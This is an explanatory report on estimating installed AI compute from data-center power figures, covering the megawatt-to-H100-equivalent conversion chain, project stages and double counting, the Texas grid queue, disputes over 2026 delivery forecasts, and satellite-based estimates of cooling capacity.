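# Data-center power capacity as a proxy for installed AI compute

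## What a megawatt figure can say about AI compute

Companies train and run AI systems in data centers, which are large buildings full of specialized chips. Developers, utilities and governments usually state a data center's size as the electric power it can draw, in megawatts or gigawatts. Researchers and policymakers often want to know its compute, the amount of calculation its chips can perform. Outsiders can often find the power capacity but seldom the compute, so power capacity serves as a proxy. Converting power to compute takes several steps, and each one adds some error.

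OpenAI (2025) gave a typical power figure in September 2025, when it announced a letter of intent with Nvidia to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. OpenAI described the hardware as "millions of GPUs" (graphics processing units, the most common type of AI chip) and gave neither a more precise count nor a computing speed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told CNBC that 10 gigawatts equals 4 to 5 million GPUs, which works out to 2,000 to 2,500 watts each. Even that count doesn't determine the total computing capacity, because the companies named a chip generation, Vera Rubin, only for the first phase. OpenAI has continued to describe capacity in watts. Its *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) lists 3 gigawatts of Nvidia capacity for inference (running finished models) and 2 gigawatts for training, and Dina's *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (2026) reports a six-year agreement for 457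 megawatts of AMD chips.

### Units and terms

A watt is a rate of energy use equal to one joule per second. A megawatt is a million watts, and a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts. A one-gigawatt site draws enough electricity for around a million US homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Epoch AI is a research organization that estimates the size of AI data centers from public evidence and provides much of the open data on the subject.

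Energy is power multiplied by time, so a 10-watt bulb uses one watt-hour in six minutes. Reports on electricity demand often give energy per year. Dividing that figure by the 8,760 hours in a year gives average power. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* does this for Seattle, which uses about 9 million megawatt-hours a year, or 1 gigawatt on average.

An accelerator is a chip specialized for AI computation, such as an Nvidia GPU, a Google TPU or an Amazon Trainium chip. Its thermal design power (TDP) is its maximum sustained power, as rated by its maker. The H100, an Nvidia chip that went on sale in 2022, has a TDP of 700 watts. Accelerators also need other equipment that draws power. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) models a server with four H100s and two ordinary processors rated at 360 watts each. The six chips' ratings total 3,520 watts,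 or 880 watts per accelerator, excluding the network switches outside the server and the cooling of the building.

Computing speed is measured in FLOP/s, arithmetic operations per second. A chip's rated speed depends on how many bits each number takes up, and the convention here is the peak rate for 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists 3.958 × 10^15 operations per second in that format, but this assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation. Epoch AI's *Methodology* halves the number to get the ordinary, or dense, rate of 1.979 × 10^15 and uses the result as a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). An accelerator with a dense 8-bit peak of 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s counts as about 2.5 H100e. The unit covers only peak arithmetic, so two chips with the same H100e value can run real work at different speeds because their memory and networking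 differ.

Facility power is all the power a data center can draw, including cooling and electrical losses. IT power is the part that reaches servers, network switches and storage. Epoch AI puts the 96 sites in its database at 15.1 gigawatts of IT power and 19.6 gigawatts of facility power. Accelerators get less than half of a site's power, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026).

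News reports often don't specify which kind of power a figure refers to. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026) gave OpenAI's planned campus in Pike County, Ohio, as roughly 8 gigawatts of "computing capacity". A day earlier, Deutscher's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (2026) gave 10 gigawatts. Cooling and losses could plausibly explain the 1.25 ratio between the two figures, but so could power that OpenAI has not reserved.

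### The conversion chain

Going from a power announcement to a computing speed takes four quantities in turn:

- Facility power = announced power × share energized
- IT power = facility power ÷ peak PUE
- Accelerators = IT power × AI share ÷ IT watts per accelerator
- Peak compute = accelerators × FLOP/s per accelerator

The share energized is the fraction of the announced power that a finished building can already use. It can be zero. For example, Nvidia and OpenAI had not signed a final agreement on their 10 gigawatts by December 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is facility power capacity divided by IT power capacity. The AI share is the fraction of IT power that goes to accelerators and their supporting equipment rather than to ordinary cloud servers. IT watts per accelerator includes each chip's share of the power used by the server, network and storage around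 it.

The following run uses invented round numbers for a company that has announced one gigawatt and finished half of it.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Announced power | as stated | 1,000 MW |
| Facility power | 1,000 MW × 0.5 | 500 MW |
| IT power | 500 MW ÷ 1.25 | 400 MW |
| IT power for AI | 400 MW × 0.9 | 360 MW |
| Accelerators | 360 MW ÷ 1,800 W | 200,000 |
| Peak compute | 200,000 × 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^21 FLOP/s |
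| In H100-equivalents | 10^21 ÷ (1.979 × 10^15) | about 505,000 H100e |

If the accelerator in this example has a TDP of 1,000 watts, dividing the announced gigawatt by the TDP alone gives a million accelerators, five times too many.

Because the chain uses only multiplication and division, a percentage error at any step carries through to the result. If the energized share is 40 percent instead of 50, the site holds 160,000 accelerators. If each accelerator also needs 2,250 watts instead of 1,800, the count drops to 128,000. Errors in opposite directions can cancel, but there is no guarantee that they will for a single site.

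It also matters whether a power figure already includes cooling. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026), which estimates the electricity use of AI data centers, applies a PUE multiplier only to sites whose power it estimates from racks, floor space or chips. It omits the multiplier where it has a validated power figure for the whole site, because that figure already includes cooling. Epoch AI's publications use both facility power, which includes cooling, and IT power, which does not. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, to pass 1 gigawatt of facility power by July 2026. A year after that forecast, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) listed the site at 824 megawatts of IT power. At the ratio of 1.3 that Epoch AI treats as typical, this corresponds to about 1,070 megawatts of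 facility power, so the lower figure does not indicate a shortfall.

When the chip count is known, the calculation can be reversed to estimate power. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) starts from 100,000 H100-class chips in servers of eight, each server drawing at most 8.5 kilowatts, for a total of about 106 megawatts of IT power. Multiplying by the PUE of the site's most demanding hours and adding a 5 percent reserve gives a design load of roughly 131 megawatts, or 1,310 watts of facility power per accelerator.

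### Why analysts start from power

Chip counts are a better starting point than power capacity, and analysts use them when they can, but they usually can't get them. Epoch AI lacks specific hardware details for most of the data centers it studies, and often does not know which company is renting the machines. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, estimates of worldwide chip sales are based on financial reports and analysts' estimates. Sales totals also don't show which data centers received the chips.

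A large power supply is hard to conceal. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, so a site with hundreds of megawatts of computers needs cooling equipment on the same scale. Most operators put this equipment on the roof or beside the building, where it is visible in satellite images, as are substations and rows of backup generators. In the United States, developers normally need an air-quality permit for diesel generators, and the application gives their number and capacity. Some grid operators also publish notices of large new loads. Epoch AI uses this kind of evidence and estimates that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. In November 2025, when the database had 13 sites, Epoch AI estimated its coverage at about 15 percent.

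Power has also become a main limit on building AI data centers. In *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026), Ardestani, Piga and colleagues at Meta write that electricity supply is now a tighter limit than accelerator supply. Newkirk and colleagues report that a grid connection takes more than five years in some US regions and that the quoted wait for new gas turbines is four to seven years.

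This scarcity of power improves the proxy. An operator short of power has good reason to fill every available megawatt with chips. Ardestani and colleagues treat data-center planning this way, choosing the number of accelerators and the power setting that yield the most computation from a fixed power budget. If chips or money ran short instead, finished halls could stand partly empty, and the same megawatts would overstate the compute inside. A company could afford the powered building well before it could afford the equipment. Per gigawatt of IT power, Epoch AI assumes $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works and $26 billion for servers and networks.

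Power capacity may be the only figure on record for a data center that has not been built yet. In a table of AI supercomputers, Epoch AI lists a computing speed for Meta's planned data center in Louisiana and labels it "a very rough estimate based on stated power capacity".

### Why the proxy is indirect

The amount of compute a megawatt supports depends on the hardware. Epoch AI ranks Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, first in the world by IT power, at 1,037 megawatts, and Colossus 2, the Memphis site of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, second at 946 megawatts. But Colossus 2 has more compute, with 1.11 million H100 equivalents (H100e) compared with 818,000 at New Carlisle. That is about 1,180 H100e per megawatt at Colossus 2 and 790 at New Carlisle. Amazon fills its data centers with its own Trainium chips, while SpaceXAI mainly buys from Nvidia.

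These numbers illustrate the point but do not fully prove it. When Epoch AI does not know which chips a site uses, it infers the likely type from the owner and opening date, then calculates compute from power. A difference in yield between two sites can therefore partly reflect Epoch AI's assumptions about hardware. But measurements from inside a company also support the point. Ardestani and colleagues found that Nvidia's GB200 generation delivers twice the performance per watt of the H100.

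The yield, or compute per megawatt, also changes over time. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity has doubled every 7 months. Together, these rates imply that compute per watt at the record-holding sites grows by a factor of about 1.4 a year, although the two records may belong to different sites. A gigawatt announced for 2028 should therefore support considerably more compute than a gigawatt that opened in 2024. Operators can also affect the yield by capping each chip's power draw below its TDP, which lets them run more chips on the same supply.

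### Installed compute, compute in use and energy

The chain ends in installed peak compute, the speed a site would reach if every accelerator ran at its rated maximum at once. Compute in use, the number of operations the chips perform each second, is always lower. Ardestani and colleagues explain that during training, chips spend part of their time fetching data from memory or exchanging it with other chips, and many calculations involve too little arithmetic per byte of data to keep the circuits fully busy. If the site in the example above averaged 40 percent of its peak, it would perform 4 × 10^20 operations per second, compared with an installed peak of 10^21.

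Measuring a data center's power draw would not be enough to determine how much compute is in use. The four-GPU server in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* draws 420 watts when idle, 12 percent of its rated power. Newkirk and colleagues put the average draw of servers in large training runs at 70 to 80 percent of the rated maximum, sustained for months. Such a server can draw most of its rated power even when it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory.

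The energy a data center uses is its average power draw multiplied by time. The average draw divided by capacity is called the load factor. Epoch AI gives 60 to 80 percent as typical for large AI data centers, because of idle time and maintenance. At a load factor of 70 percent, the 500-megawatt facility in the example draws 350 megawatts on average and uses about 3.07 million megawatt-hours a year. Dividing that total by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the average draw of 350 megawatts. An analyst who mistook this for capacity would estimate 140,000 accelerators instead of 200,000. Dividing the average draw by the load factor corrects the error, but few operators publish an estimate of their load factor.

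## Announced, contracted and energized capacity

The first factor in the conversion chain is the share of capacity that is energized. This share can range from zero to one, so an error in it can outweigh an error in any later factor. To find it, an analyst has to establish which stage the project has reached.

### From press release to running chips

A large data center project goes through roughly nine stages, and each leaves different evidence.

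| Stage | Evidence that a project has reached it | What the project may still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Press release, real-estate filing or non-binding letter of intent | Everything else |
| Site control | Deed, purchase agreement, long-term ground lease or exclusivity agreement | Power and permits |
| Grid request | Entry in the grid operator's queue | The operator's studies and approval |
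| Supply agreement | Signed agreement with a utility, or orders and air permits for on-site generators | Power lines, substations or fuel |
| Customer lease | Securities filing or earnings statement from the landlord or tenant | A building |
| Construction | Building permits and images of foundations and walls | Cooling and electrical equipment |
| Energization | The grid operator's approval, and images of finished cooling equipment | Servers |
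| Server installation | Statement from the operator or a supplier | Testing and handover to the customer |
| Operation | Metered power draw, or revenue from the customer | Nothing |

A project's early stages are weak evidence that its capacity will be built. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) consider a project past its riskiest phase once it has at least two, and preferably all three, of secured land, a defined power source and approved permits. They also look for orders of equipment with long delivery times, because those orders require deposits. They work at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts of data center construction.

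The order of the stages varies. Cloud companies often lease buildings that don't exist yet, and a campus with its own gas turbines may never file a grid request. In *Data center outlook*, Wang (2026) counted projects for Sightline Climate, another firm that sells energy and infrastructure data. Projects that generate some or all of their power on site made up less than 10 percent of the count but nearly half of the announced capacity. Nearly half of all projects had disclosed no plan for power. A grid operator's queue can therefore miss a large part of the announced capacity.

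How long a data center takes to develop depends heavily on who is building it. *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026), from Bloomberg's energy research business BloombergNEF, puts development in the United States at 5.3 years for the four largest cloud companies (Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon) and 8.4 years for everyone else. Most of the difference arises before construction starts, a stage that takes 3 years for the large companies and 5.7 years for the others. Construction itself takes the remaining 2.3 and 2.7 years, respectively.

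BloombergNEF found that companies that had never built a data center announced 52 of the 100 largest US projects, and those 52 projects total 87 gigawatts. It also compared the planned size of each of the 100 projects with the largest data center its developer had already delivered. The median ratio of planned to delivered size was 8.7 in late 2025, up from 2.1 in early 2015.

### The stage behind each published total

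Published totals for "data center capacity" differ partly because they count projects from different stages of development. Sightline's total of 190 gigawatts covers 777 projects larger than 50 megawatts that developers have announced worldwide since 2024. CleanTechnica's *Good News* (2026) quotes the writer Edward Zitron on a similar total from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie of 241 gigawatts of disclosed capacity, only 33 percent of which was under active development. That would be about 80 gigawatts, though the figure is secondhand and "active development" could include work well short of construction.

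At the end of September 2025, 23.1 gigawatts of IT capacity were under construction at 831 sites worldwide, including 15.9 gigawatts in the United States, according to BloombergNEF figures in *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* (Arnold, 2026). Sightline's total for announced capacity is about eight times as large. Some of the difference comes from scope, since BloombergNEF reports IT power and includes small sites and ordinary cloud data centers.

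### Contracted with whom?

"Contracted" power can refer to a contract with a utility, a landlord or a computing customer, although the word suggests a project well past the announcement stage. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia GPUs, publishes both contracted and active power, so the gap between signing and operating is unusually easy to follow. The year-end figures in the table below come from CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*. The others come from AllMind's *Q3 2025 CoreWeave Inc Earnings Call* (2025), MarketBeat's *CoreWeave Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Reports $2.58 Billion Q2 2026 Revenue Amid Infrastructure Expansion* (2026) and Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026).

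| Quarter ending | Active power | Contracted power | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | about 590 MW | 2.9 GW | 20% |
| December 2025 | over 850 MW | about 3.1 GW | 27% |
| March 2026 | over 1 GW | over 3.5 GW | 29% |
| June 2026 | 1.5 GW | about 3.7 GW | 41% |
| September 2026 | over 1.7 GW | over 4.6 GW | 37% |

CoreWeave's "contracted" power is mostly power that landlords have promised to supply in leased buildings, whether or not customers have ordered the computing. In the autumn of 2025, the company told investors that it still had more than 1 gigawatt of contracted capacity available to sell, according to AllMind's transcript. In the first quarter of 2026, chief executive Mike Intrator said that all the newly contracted power had come through long-term leases.

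A data-center tenant and its landlord may both report the same megawatts as contracted capacity. Blockspace's *Cloud computing startup CoreWeave guns for public markets* describes 590 megawatts that CoreWeave had contracted from Core Scientific, a company converting Bitcoin mines into AI data centers. CoreWeave's active power in September 2025 was also 590 megawatts, by coincidence. If Core Scientific has a contract with a utility and CoreWeave has one with an AI company, all four firms can truthfully describe the same power as contracted, and adding their figures would count it several times.

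Contracted power is also a poor guide to when capacity will come online. In September 2025, CoreWeave had about 2.3 gigawatts under contract that were not yet active. Over the next year its active power rose by about 1.1 gigawatts, so at most 48 percent of that backlog came into use. This pace was consistent with the company's own schedule, since in spring 2026 Intrator expected most of the contracted power to come online by the end of 2027. In the third quarter of 2026, contracting sped up while delivery slowed, with CoreWeave adding more than 900 megawatts of contracts but only about 200 megawatts of active power.

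### One campus, several announcements

A single campus can involve a developer, a cloud company, a chip maker and an AI lab, and each has reasons to announce it. SoftBank's SB Energy is developing the Pike County campus in Ohio, OpenAI is leasing it, and Nvidia is backing its first phase. If all three include Pike County in their totals, adding them counts the campus three times.

Chip deals also cause double counting, on a larger scale. In autumn 2025 OpenAI announced deals for 10 gigawatts of systems with Nvidia, 6 gigawatts with AMD and 10 gigawatts of custom chips with Broadcom, a total of 26 gigawatts. OpenAI and its partners announce the buildings for this equipment separately, so an analyst who adds chip deals to campuses counts both the servers and the buildings that will hold them. Smaller deals may also be part of larger ones. For example, OpenAI's TensorWave agreement could count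 toward the 6 gigawatts from AMD.

The deals also run for several years. Spread evenly over five years, 26 gigawatts would be 5.2 gigawatts a year. That is still a lot for one company, since BloombergNEF estimates that the US grid has never connected more than 10 gigawatts of new data center demand in a year.

Companies sometimes leave it unclear whether their capacity figures overlap. CoreWeave aims for more than 8 gigawatts of active power by 2030 and has a 5-gigawatt arrangement with Nvidia. On a call transcribed by MarketBeat, an analyst asked how the 5 gigawatts fitted within the 8. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, replied that Nvidia's support would let the company secure sites faster, but he did not say how much the two figures overlap. It is safer to assume that the 5 gigawatts count toward the target than to add them to it.

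Another error is giving a whole campus the opening date of its first phase. Cloudburst, a developer in San Marcos, Texas, announced a 1.2-gigawatt site with 50 megawatts due in 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues found public estimates that put the entire 1.2 gigawatts in 2026, 24 times what the company had announced for that year.

An analyst can avoid most of these errors by recording capacity for each physical site and phase, with one power figure and one date per building. Chip deals then help identify the hardware inside a building but don't add to the total capacity.

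### The Texas grid queue

Grid requests need separate treatment because outsiders usually can't match them to sites. The largest published example is the queue at ERCOT, which operates the grid that serves most of Texas. Requests from large users in that queue rose from 63 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 226 gigawatts in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* (2025). Knuhtsen and colleagues write that the total had passed 410 gigawatts by April 2026, with more than 87 percent of it from data centers. Record demand from all users on the Texas grid is 85.5 gigawatts, reached in August 2023, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy*.

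Part of the increase reflects when ERCOT recorded requests. LLI Radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, a dataset compiled from ERCOT's reports, attributes a jump in March 2026 largely to 137 newly received requests, totaling about 140 gigawatts, that ERCOT added at once.

Many requests are also alternatives to one another. EconoTimes' *An Estimate Puts U.S. Data-Center Buildout at 35% of Announced Capacity* (2026) explains that a developer who wants one data center may apply at several locations and build wherever power comes first. If a developer requests 500 megawatts at each of four sites but intends to build only one, the queue grows by 2,000 megawatts. Knuhtsen and colleagues classify 311 gigawatts of the Texas demand as "phantom". Other analysts can't easily check that number, because ERCOT's rules require it to publish the queue only as total megawatts.

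ERCOT publishes totals by stage, which are far more useful than the headline figure. The stages in ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) include requests under review, projects with approved planning studies, projects approved to energize but not yet operating, and projects that ERCOT has observed in operation. S&P Global reported that the queue held 188 gigawatts in August 2025, of which 82 gigawatts had studies under review and 22 gigawatts had either approved studies or approval to energize. According to LLI Radar, 9.0 gigawatts were approved to energize and 3.9 gigawatts were observed operating in March 2026. The operating figure is less than 1 percent of the total queue in April 2026.

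ERCOT's 3.9 gigawatts is the sum of the highest power each project has ever drawn, whenever that peak occurred, so even this figure is not quite energized capacity. A data center energized for 400 megawatts but with servers in only half its halls might therefore appear as 200 megawatts. This is an advantage for estimating installed chips, because power draw follows the equipment more closely than connection size does, but the total also includes large users other than data centers.

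Texas has tried to make requests more informative through Senate Bill 6, which requires applicants to document control of a site and pay at least $100,000 for a study, a small sum for a project that costs billions. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that speculative filings then began to slow, and ERCOT noted in mid-March 2026 that cancellations had reduced the queue slightly. But the queue later reached 438 gigawatts at the time of a rule change in June, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Colocation in ERCOT Evolves, Virginia Fast Track, and More* (2026).

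ERCOT previously studied each project separately, but the June rules let it study requests of 75 megawatts or more in batches. ERCOT (2026) classifies projects that completed earlier studies and met set criteria as "base load" for the first batch. That status should be a better sign of a real project than a place in the queue.

### The dispute over 2026 deliveries

Two data firms disagreed publicly in 2026 about how much of the capacity announced for that year would open on time. In February, Wang wrote that 30 to 50 percent of it was unlikely to come online by year-end. Sightline's database listed at least 16 gigawatts due in 2026 across roughly 140 projects. Of that, about 5 gigawatts was under construction and about 11 gigawatts showed no visible progress, although a typical build takes 12 to 18 months.

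Taken literally, these numbers imply more delays than the 30 to 50 percent Sightline predicted. If building a site took at least a year, one with no construction in February could not open by December, so 11 of the 16 gigawatts, or 69 percent, would be late. Wang based the lower forecast on the previous year, when 26 percent of expected capacity was delayed and another 10 percent of projects quietly moved their opening dates. That forecast makes sense if construction had begun at some sites without Sightline detecting it.

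Sightline Climate (2026) and Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) described a share of global capacity, but by April news outlets were writing about the United States alone. KSST Radio's *Half of Planned U.S. Data Centers for 2026 Delayed or Canceled* (2026) reported that up to 12 gigawatts were due and that about a third of the projects had broken ground. Knuhtsen and colleagues, citing Bloomberg's coverage of Sightline's data, report that about 5 of roughly 12 gigawatts were under construction. If 5 gigawatts is right for both the world and the United States, nearly all the construction Sightline had found was American.

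The word "canceled" was also misleading. Sightline had counted only nine canceled projects, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed*.

Knuhtsen and colleagues replied in June that Sightline's sample had too many large, publicized projects by inexperienced developers, which are the most likely to fall behind schedule. By their satellite analysis, two large cloud companies alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction. They said that over the previous six months their forecast for the end of 2026 had changed by about 1 percent for North American sites that the largest cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5 percent for colocation, meaning data centers built to lease to others.

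A stable forecast can still be wrong, and outsiders can't inspect most of the data behind SemiAnalysis's forecast because the company sells it. Sightline also has a commercial interest. BloombergNEF counts 15.9 gigawatts under construction in the United States, about three times Sightline's 5 gigawatts, which gives SemiAnalysis some independent support. The comparison is loose because BloombergNEF includes smaller sites and projects due after 2026, but it suggests that Sightline's figure doesn't cover all US construction.

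*Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported in July on an outlook from a firm called Currence. That outlook has the same figures as Sightline's February outlook (777 projects, 190 gigawatts, 16 gigawatts due and 5 gigawatts under construction), so it cannot count as independent confirmation of Sightline's forecast.

CoreWeave had aimed for more than 1.7 gigawatts of active power by the end of 2026, as SemiAnalysis had also forecast. It passed that level in the third quarter, when its year-end guidance was more than 1.85 gigawatts. This fits SemiAnalysis's view that established operators were largely on schedule. But CoreWeave added only about 0.85 gigawatts in the first nine months of the year, or about 5 percent of Sightline's 16 gigawatts. It also spreads its equipment across about 50 data centers, so it can meet its target even if one building is late.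 A proper test of either forecast requires counting deliveries across the whole industry after the year ends.

Sightline and SemiAnalysis disagree less than their headlines suggest. Sightline started with the capacity developers had promised and expected a large part of it to be late, while SemiAnalysis had already left most of that capacity out of its 2026 forecast. Sightline's warning about delays matters when estimating a number of chips from a press release. A count of buildings under construction is the better starting point for estimating the total compute installed in a given year.

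Forecasts for later years can't rely as much on construction. In July 2026 BloombergNEF raised its forecast for US data center capacity in 2030 by 52 percent, to 118 gigawatts, mainly because the announced pipeline had grown by 101 gigawatts since December. BloombergNEF discounts announcements heavily, but a wave of speculative ones could still raise its forecast. It also expects power availability to limit construction, and calculates that by 2033 projected chip sales would require 63 gigawatts more US capacity than developers will be able to build.

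### Two delayed projects

The New Jersey campus of Nebius, another company that rents out AI chips, shows how a project can fall behind schedule after construction starts. The developer, DataOne, had never built a data center in the United States. In March 2025 it promised 25 megawatts by July, 50 by September and 100 by the end of the year. Knuhtsen and colleagues compared these promises with later statements and satellite images.

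In June the date for the first delivery moved to August. In September an executive said the 50-megawatt building was almost ready, but images from that month showed workers installing only enough rooftop cooling equipment for 25 megawatts. The first 25 megawatts arrived around October. In mid-December workers were still installing cooling for the second 25, so only about 25 of the 100 megawatts promised for year-end were energized. SemiAnalysis estimates that the full 50 megawatts were ready in January or February 2026.

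The building's shell went up quickly, but late deliveries from suppliers delayed the project by about two months, and the cooling and electrical systems then took much longer than the shell. An analyst who saw a finished roof in the autumn and assumed 100 megawatts at year-end would have estimated four times the actual number of chips. Even so, Knuhtsen and colleagues point out that 10 to 11 months is very fast for a 50-megawatt building.

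A campus that STACK Infrastructure is developing with Oracle in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, ran into problems with permits and fuel. It was publicly scheduled to start construction in late 2025 and operations in late 2026, using gas turbines in two separate on-site power systems. In November 2025 the developers applied for air permits that would keep each system just below 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the level at which stricter rules apply. State regulators calculated that the two systems could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In March 2026, after receiving about 7,155 comments, the regulators postponed their decision to July and ordered a public hearing.

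Oracle withdrew the turbine applications on April 27 and applied to use fuel cells, which would emit only about 37 tons. The fuel cells still needed gas from a pipeline that had not been built. The pipeline company had planned to open it on August 15, 2026. In March, New Mexico's land office refused the pipeline a route across state land. In April, staff at the federal energy regulator objected that the state's historic preservation office had not signed off. The company missed the deadline to resolve the objection, and on May 15 the regulator opened a full review.

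On June 10, Oracle told investors it still expected delivery to its customer in the first half of 2027. SemiAnalysis moved its estimate for first power to 2029. The project had land, a well-funded tenant and a chosen power technology but no legal route for its fuel, a problem that images of the construction site would not have shown.

### Weighting a pipeline by stage

A stage-weighted estimate multiplies the capacity of each part of a project by the chance that it will have power by a given date. It should also allow for the time between energization and when the chips start running. CoreWeave's finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, told investors on a call transcribed by MarketBeat that fitting out a powered building takes one to two months on average, and that new capacity typically earns revenue by the third month. CoreWeave specializes in fast installation, so other operators may need longer.

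The following example uses three invented projects with a combined headline of 2,000 megawatts, as an analyst might see them at the end of 2026:

- Project A has energized all of its 300 megawatts. Servers are running on 200 megawatts, and crews are installing them on 100 megawatts that arrived in December.
- Project B has 500 megawatts under construction. Its developer promises half for June 2027 and half for the end of November 2027.
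- Project C is a 1,200-megawatt announcement with a 2027 opening date, an option to buy land and no power agreement.

At that moment 300 megawatts are energized, 15 percent of the headline, and 200 megawatts have running chips.

The analyst has to assign probabilities when estimating capacity for the end of 2027. If installation takes two months, only capacity energized by October 31 will have running chips at year-end.

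| Part | Size | Chance energized by Oct. 31 | Expected running at year-end | Chance energized by Dec. 31 | Expected energized at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, running | 200 MW | 100% | 200 MW | 100% | 200 MW |
| A, being fitted out | 100 MW | 100% | 100 MW | 100% | 100 MW |
| B, first half | 250 MW | 80% | 200 MW | 90% | 225 MW |
| B, second half | 250 MW | 10% | 25 MW | 60% | 150 MW |
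| C | 1,200 MW | 2% | 24 MW | 5% | 60 MW |
| Total | 2,000 MW | | 549 MW | | 735 MW |

The expected capacity is about 735 megawatts energized and 549 megawatts running. Most of the difference comes from the second half of Project B, which is due too late in the year for its servers to be ready even if it opens on time.

Installation time matters most when capacity is growing quickly. If a company's energized power doubles every year and chips take two months to install, about 11 percent of its energized power has no running chips at any moment. That share is zero for a company that has stopped growing.

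The projects and weights in the table are invented. Real weights should come from the record of similar projects at the same stage, and they must refer to a specific date. EconoTimes reports an unattributed estimate that about 35 percent of announced US capacity may eventually be built. That estimate should not be used as a weight for 2027, because it would count a project that doesn't open until 2031. Applying it to Project C would wrongly raise the project's expected energized power from 60 to 420 megawatts and the total from 735 to 1,095.

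The result is an average over possible outcomes, so it suits a large pipeline better than a single site. Project C will almost certainly have no power at the end of 2027, and if it has any, it will likely have far more than 60 megawatts. Adding more projects evens out such errors only if their delays are independent. A transformer shortage or a slow grid operator can delay many sites at once, so the error in a national total can remain large even with hundreds of projects.

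## Estimating a site's power from satellite images and permits

Owners of finished data centers often publish no power figure, or publish one without saying whether it includes cooling. Outsiders can still estimate the power, mainly from a site's cooling equipment. Epoch AI publishes its method and many of its later corrections.

### Finding the site

Epoch AI usually learns of a site from a company announcement, a news report or a commercial database, which may name only a city or county. Its analysts then search satellite images of the area. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI looked for freshly cleared land there. It recognized the buildings because they matched those at an Amazon site it already knew in Indiana.

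Warehouses and factories can look much like data centers, so Epoch AI looks for a combination of cooling units with fans, a row of backup generators along the building, and a substation nearby. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite are sharp enough to date land clearing and new roofs. Counting fans requires commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimeters or less.

These features show that a building is a data center, but not always what it is used for. In April 2026, Epoch AI removed five data centers and a tent-like building from its estimate for Meta's Prometheus site. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, an industry expert had said the tent was not for AI and the five data centers were not the ones Meta had refitted with H100s. The correction lowered the site's projected compute from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e.

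### From fans to megawatts

A site's cooling capacity has to be at least as large as its computing load. The analyst first identifies the type of equipment, because fans of similar size can remove very different amounts of heat:

- An air-cooled chiller is a refrigeration machine, often a long box with rows of small fans on top.
- A cooling tower evaporates some of the water that passes through it, which removes a lot of heat per fan.
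- A dry cooler blows air over coils of hot liquid and evaporates nothing.

Epoch AI gathered the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted regressions to them, which are formulas that predict a unit's capacity from its visible features. For an air-cooled chiller, the regression uses the number of fans. Cooling towers have a separate model, and fan diameter and floor space also help to predict capacity. Two more steps lead to the power of the site:

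- IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
- Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead is cooling capacity divided by IT power. It is greater than 1 because power supplies and lights also give off heat. Epoch AI places it below peak PUE.

One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI's model gives them a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, or about 15 megawatts per fan. A permit document lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons per minute correspond to one cooling-tower ton, which is 4,396 watts of heat. This flow therefore corresponds to 48,160 tons, or 211.7 megawatts, which is within 1 percent of the model's result.

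Estimating IT power from the towers' capacity is less certain. An illustrative cooling overhead of 1.1 would give the building 191 megawatts of IT power. But Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only 79 megawatts for each building on the site, and neither that page nor the methodology explains the difference. Google may have installed spare towers or left room for denser chips. The permit confirms the towers' capacity, but the building's IT power could be less than half of what they can cool.

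### How accurate the cooling model is

Epoch AI found two cases with a known cooling capacity, and its estimates were nearly exact in both. In other cases, it had to compare the model's results with another estimate, such as IT power calculated from a chip count. The results were between 77 and 118 percent of those estimates.

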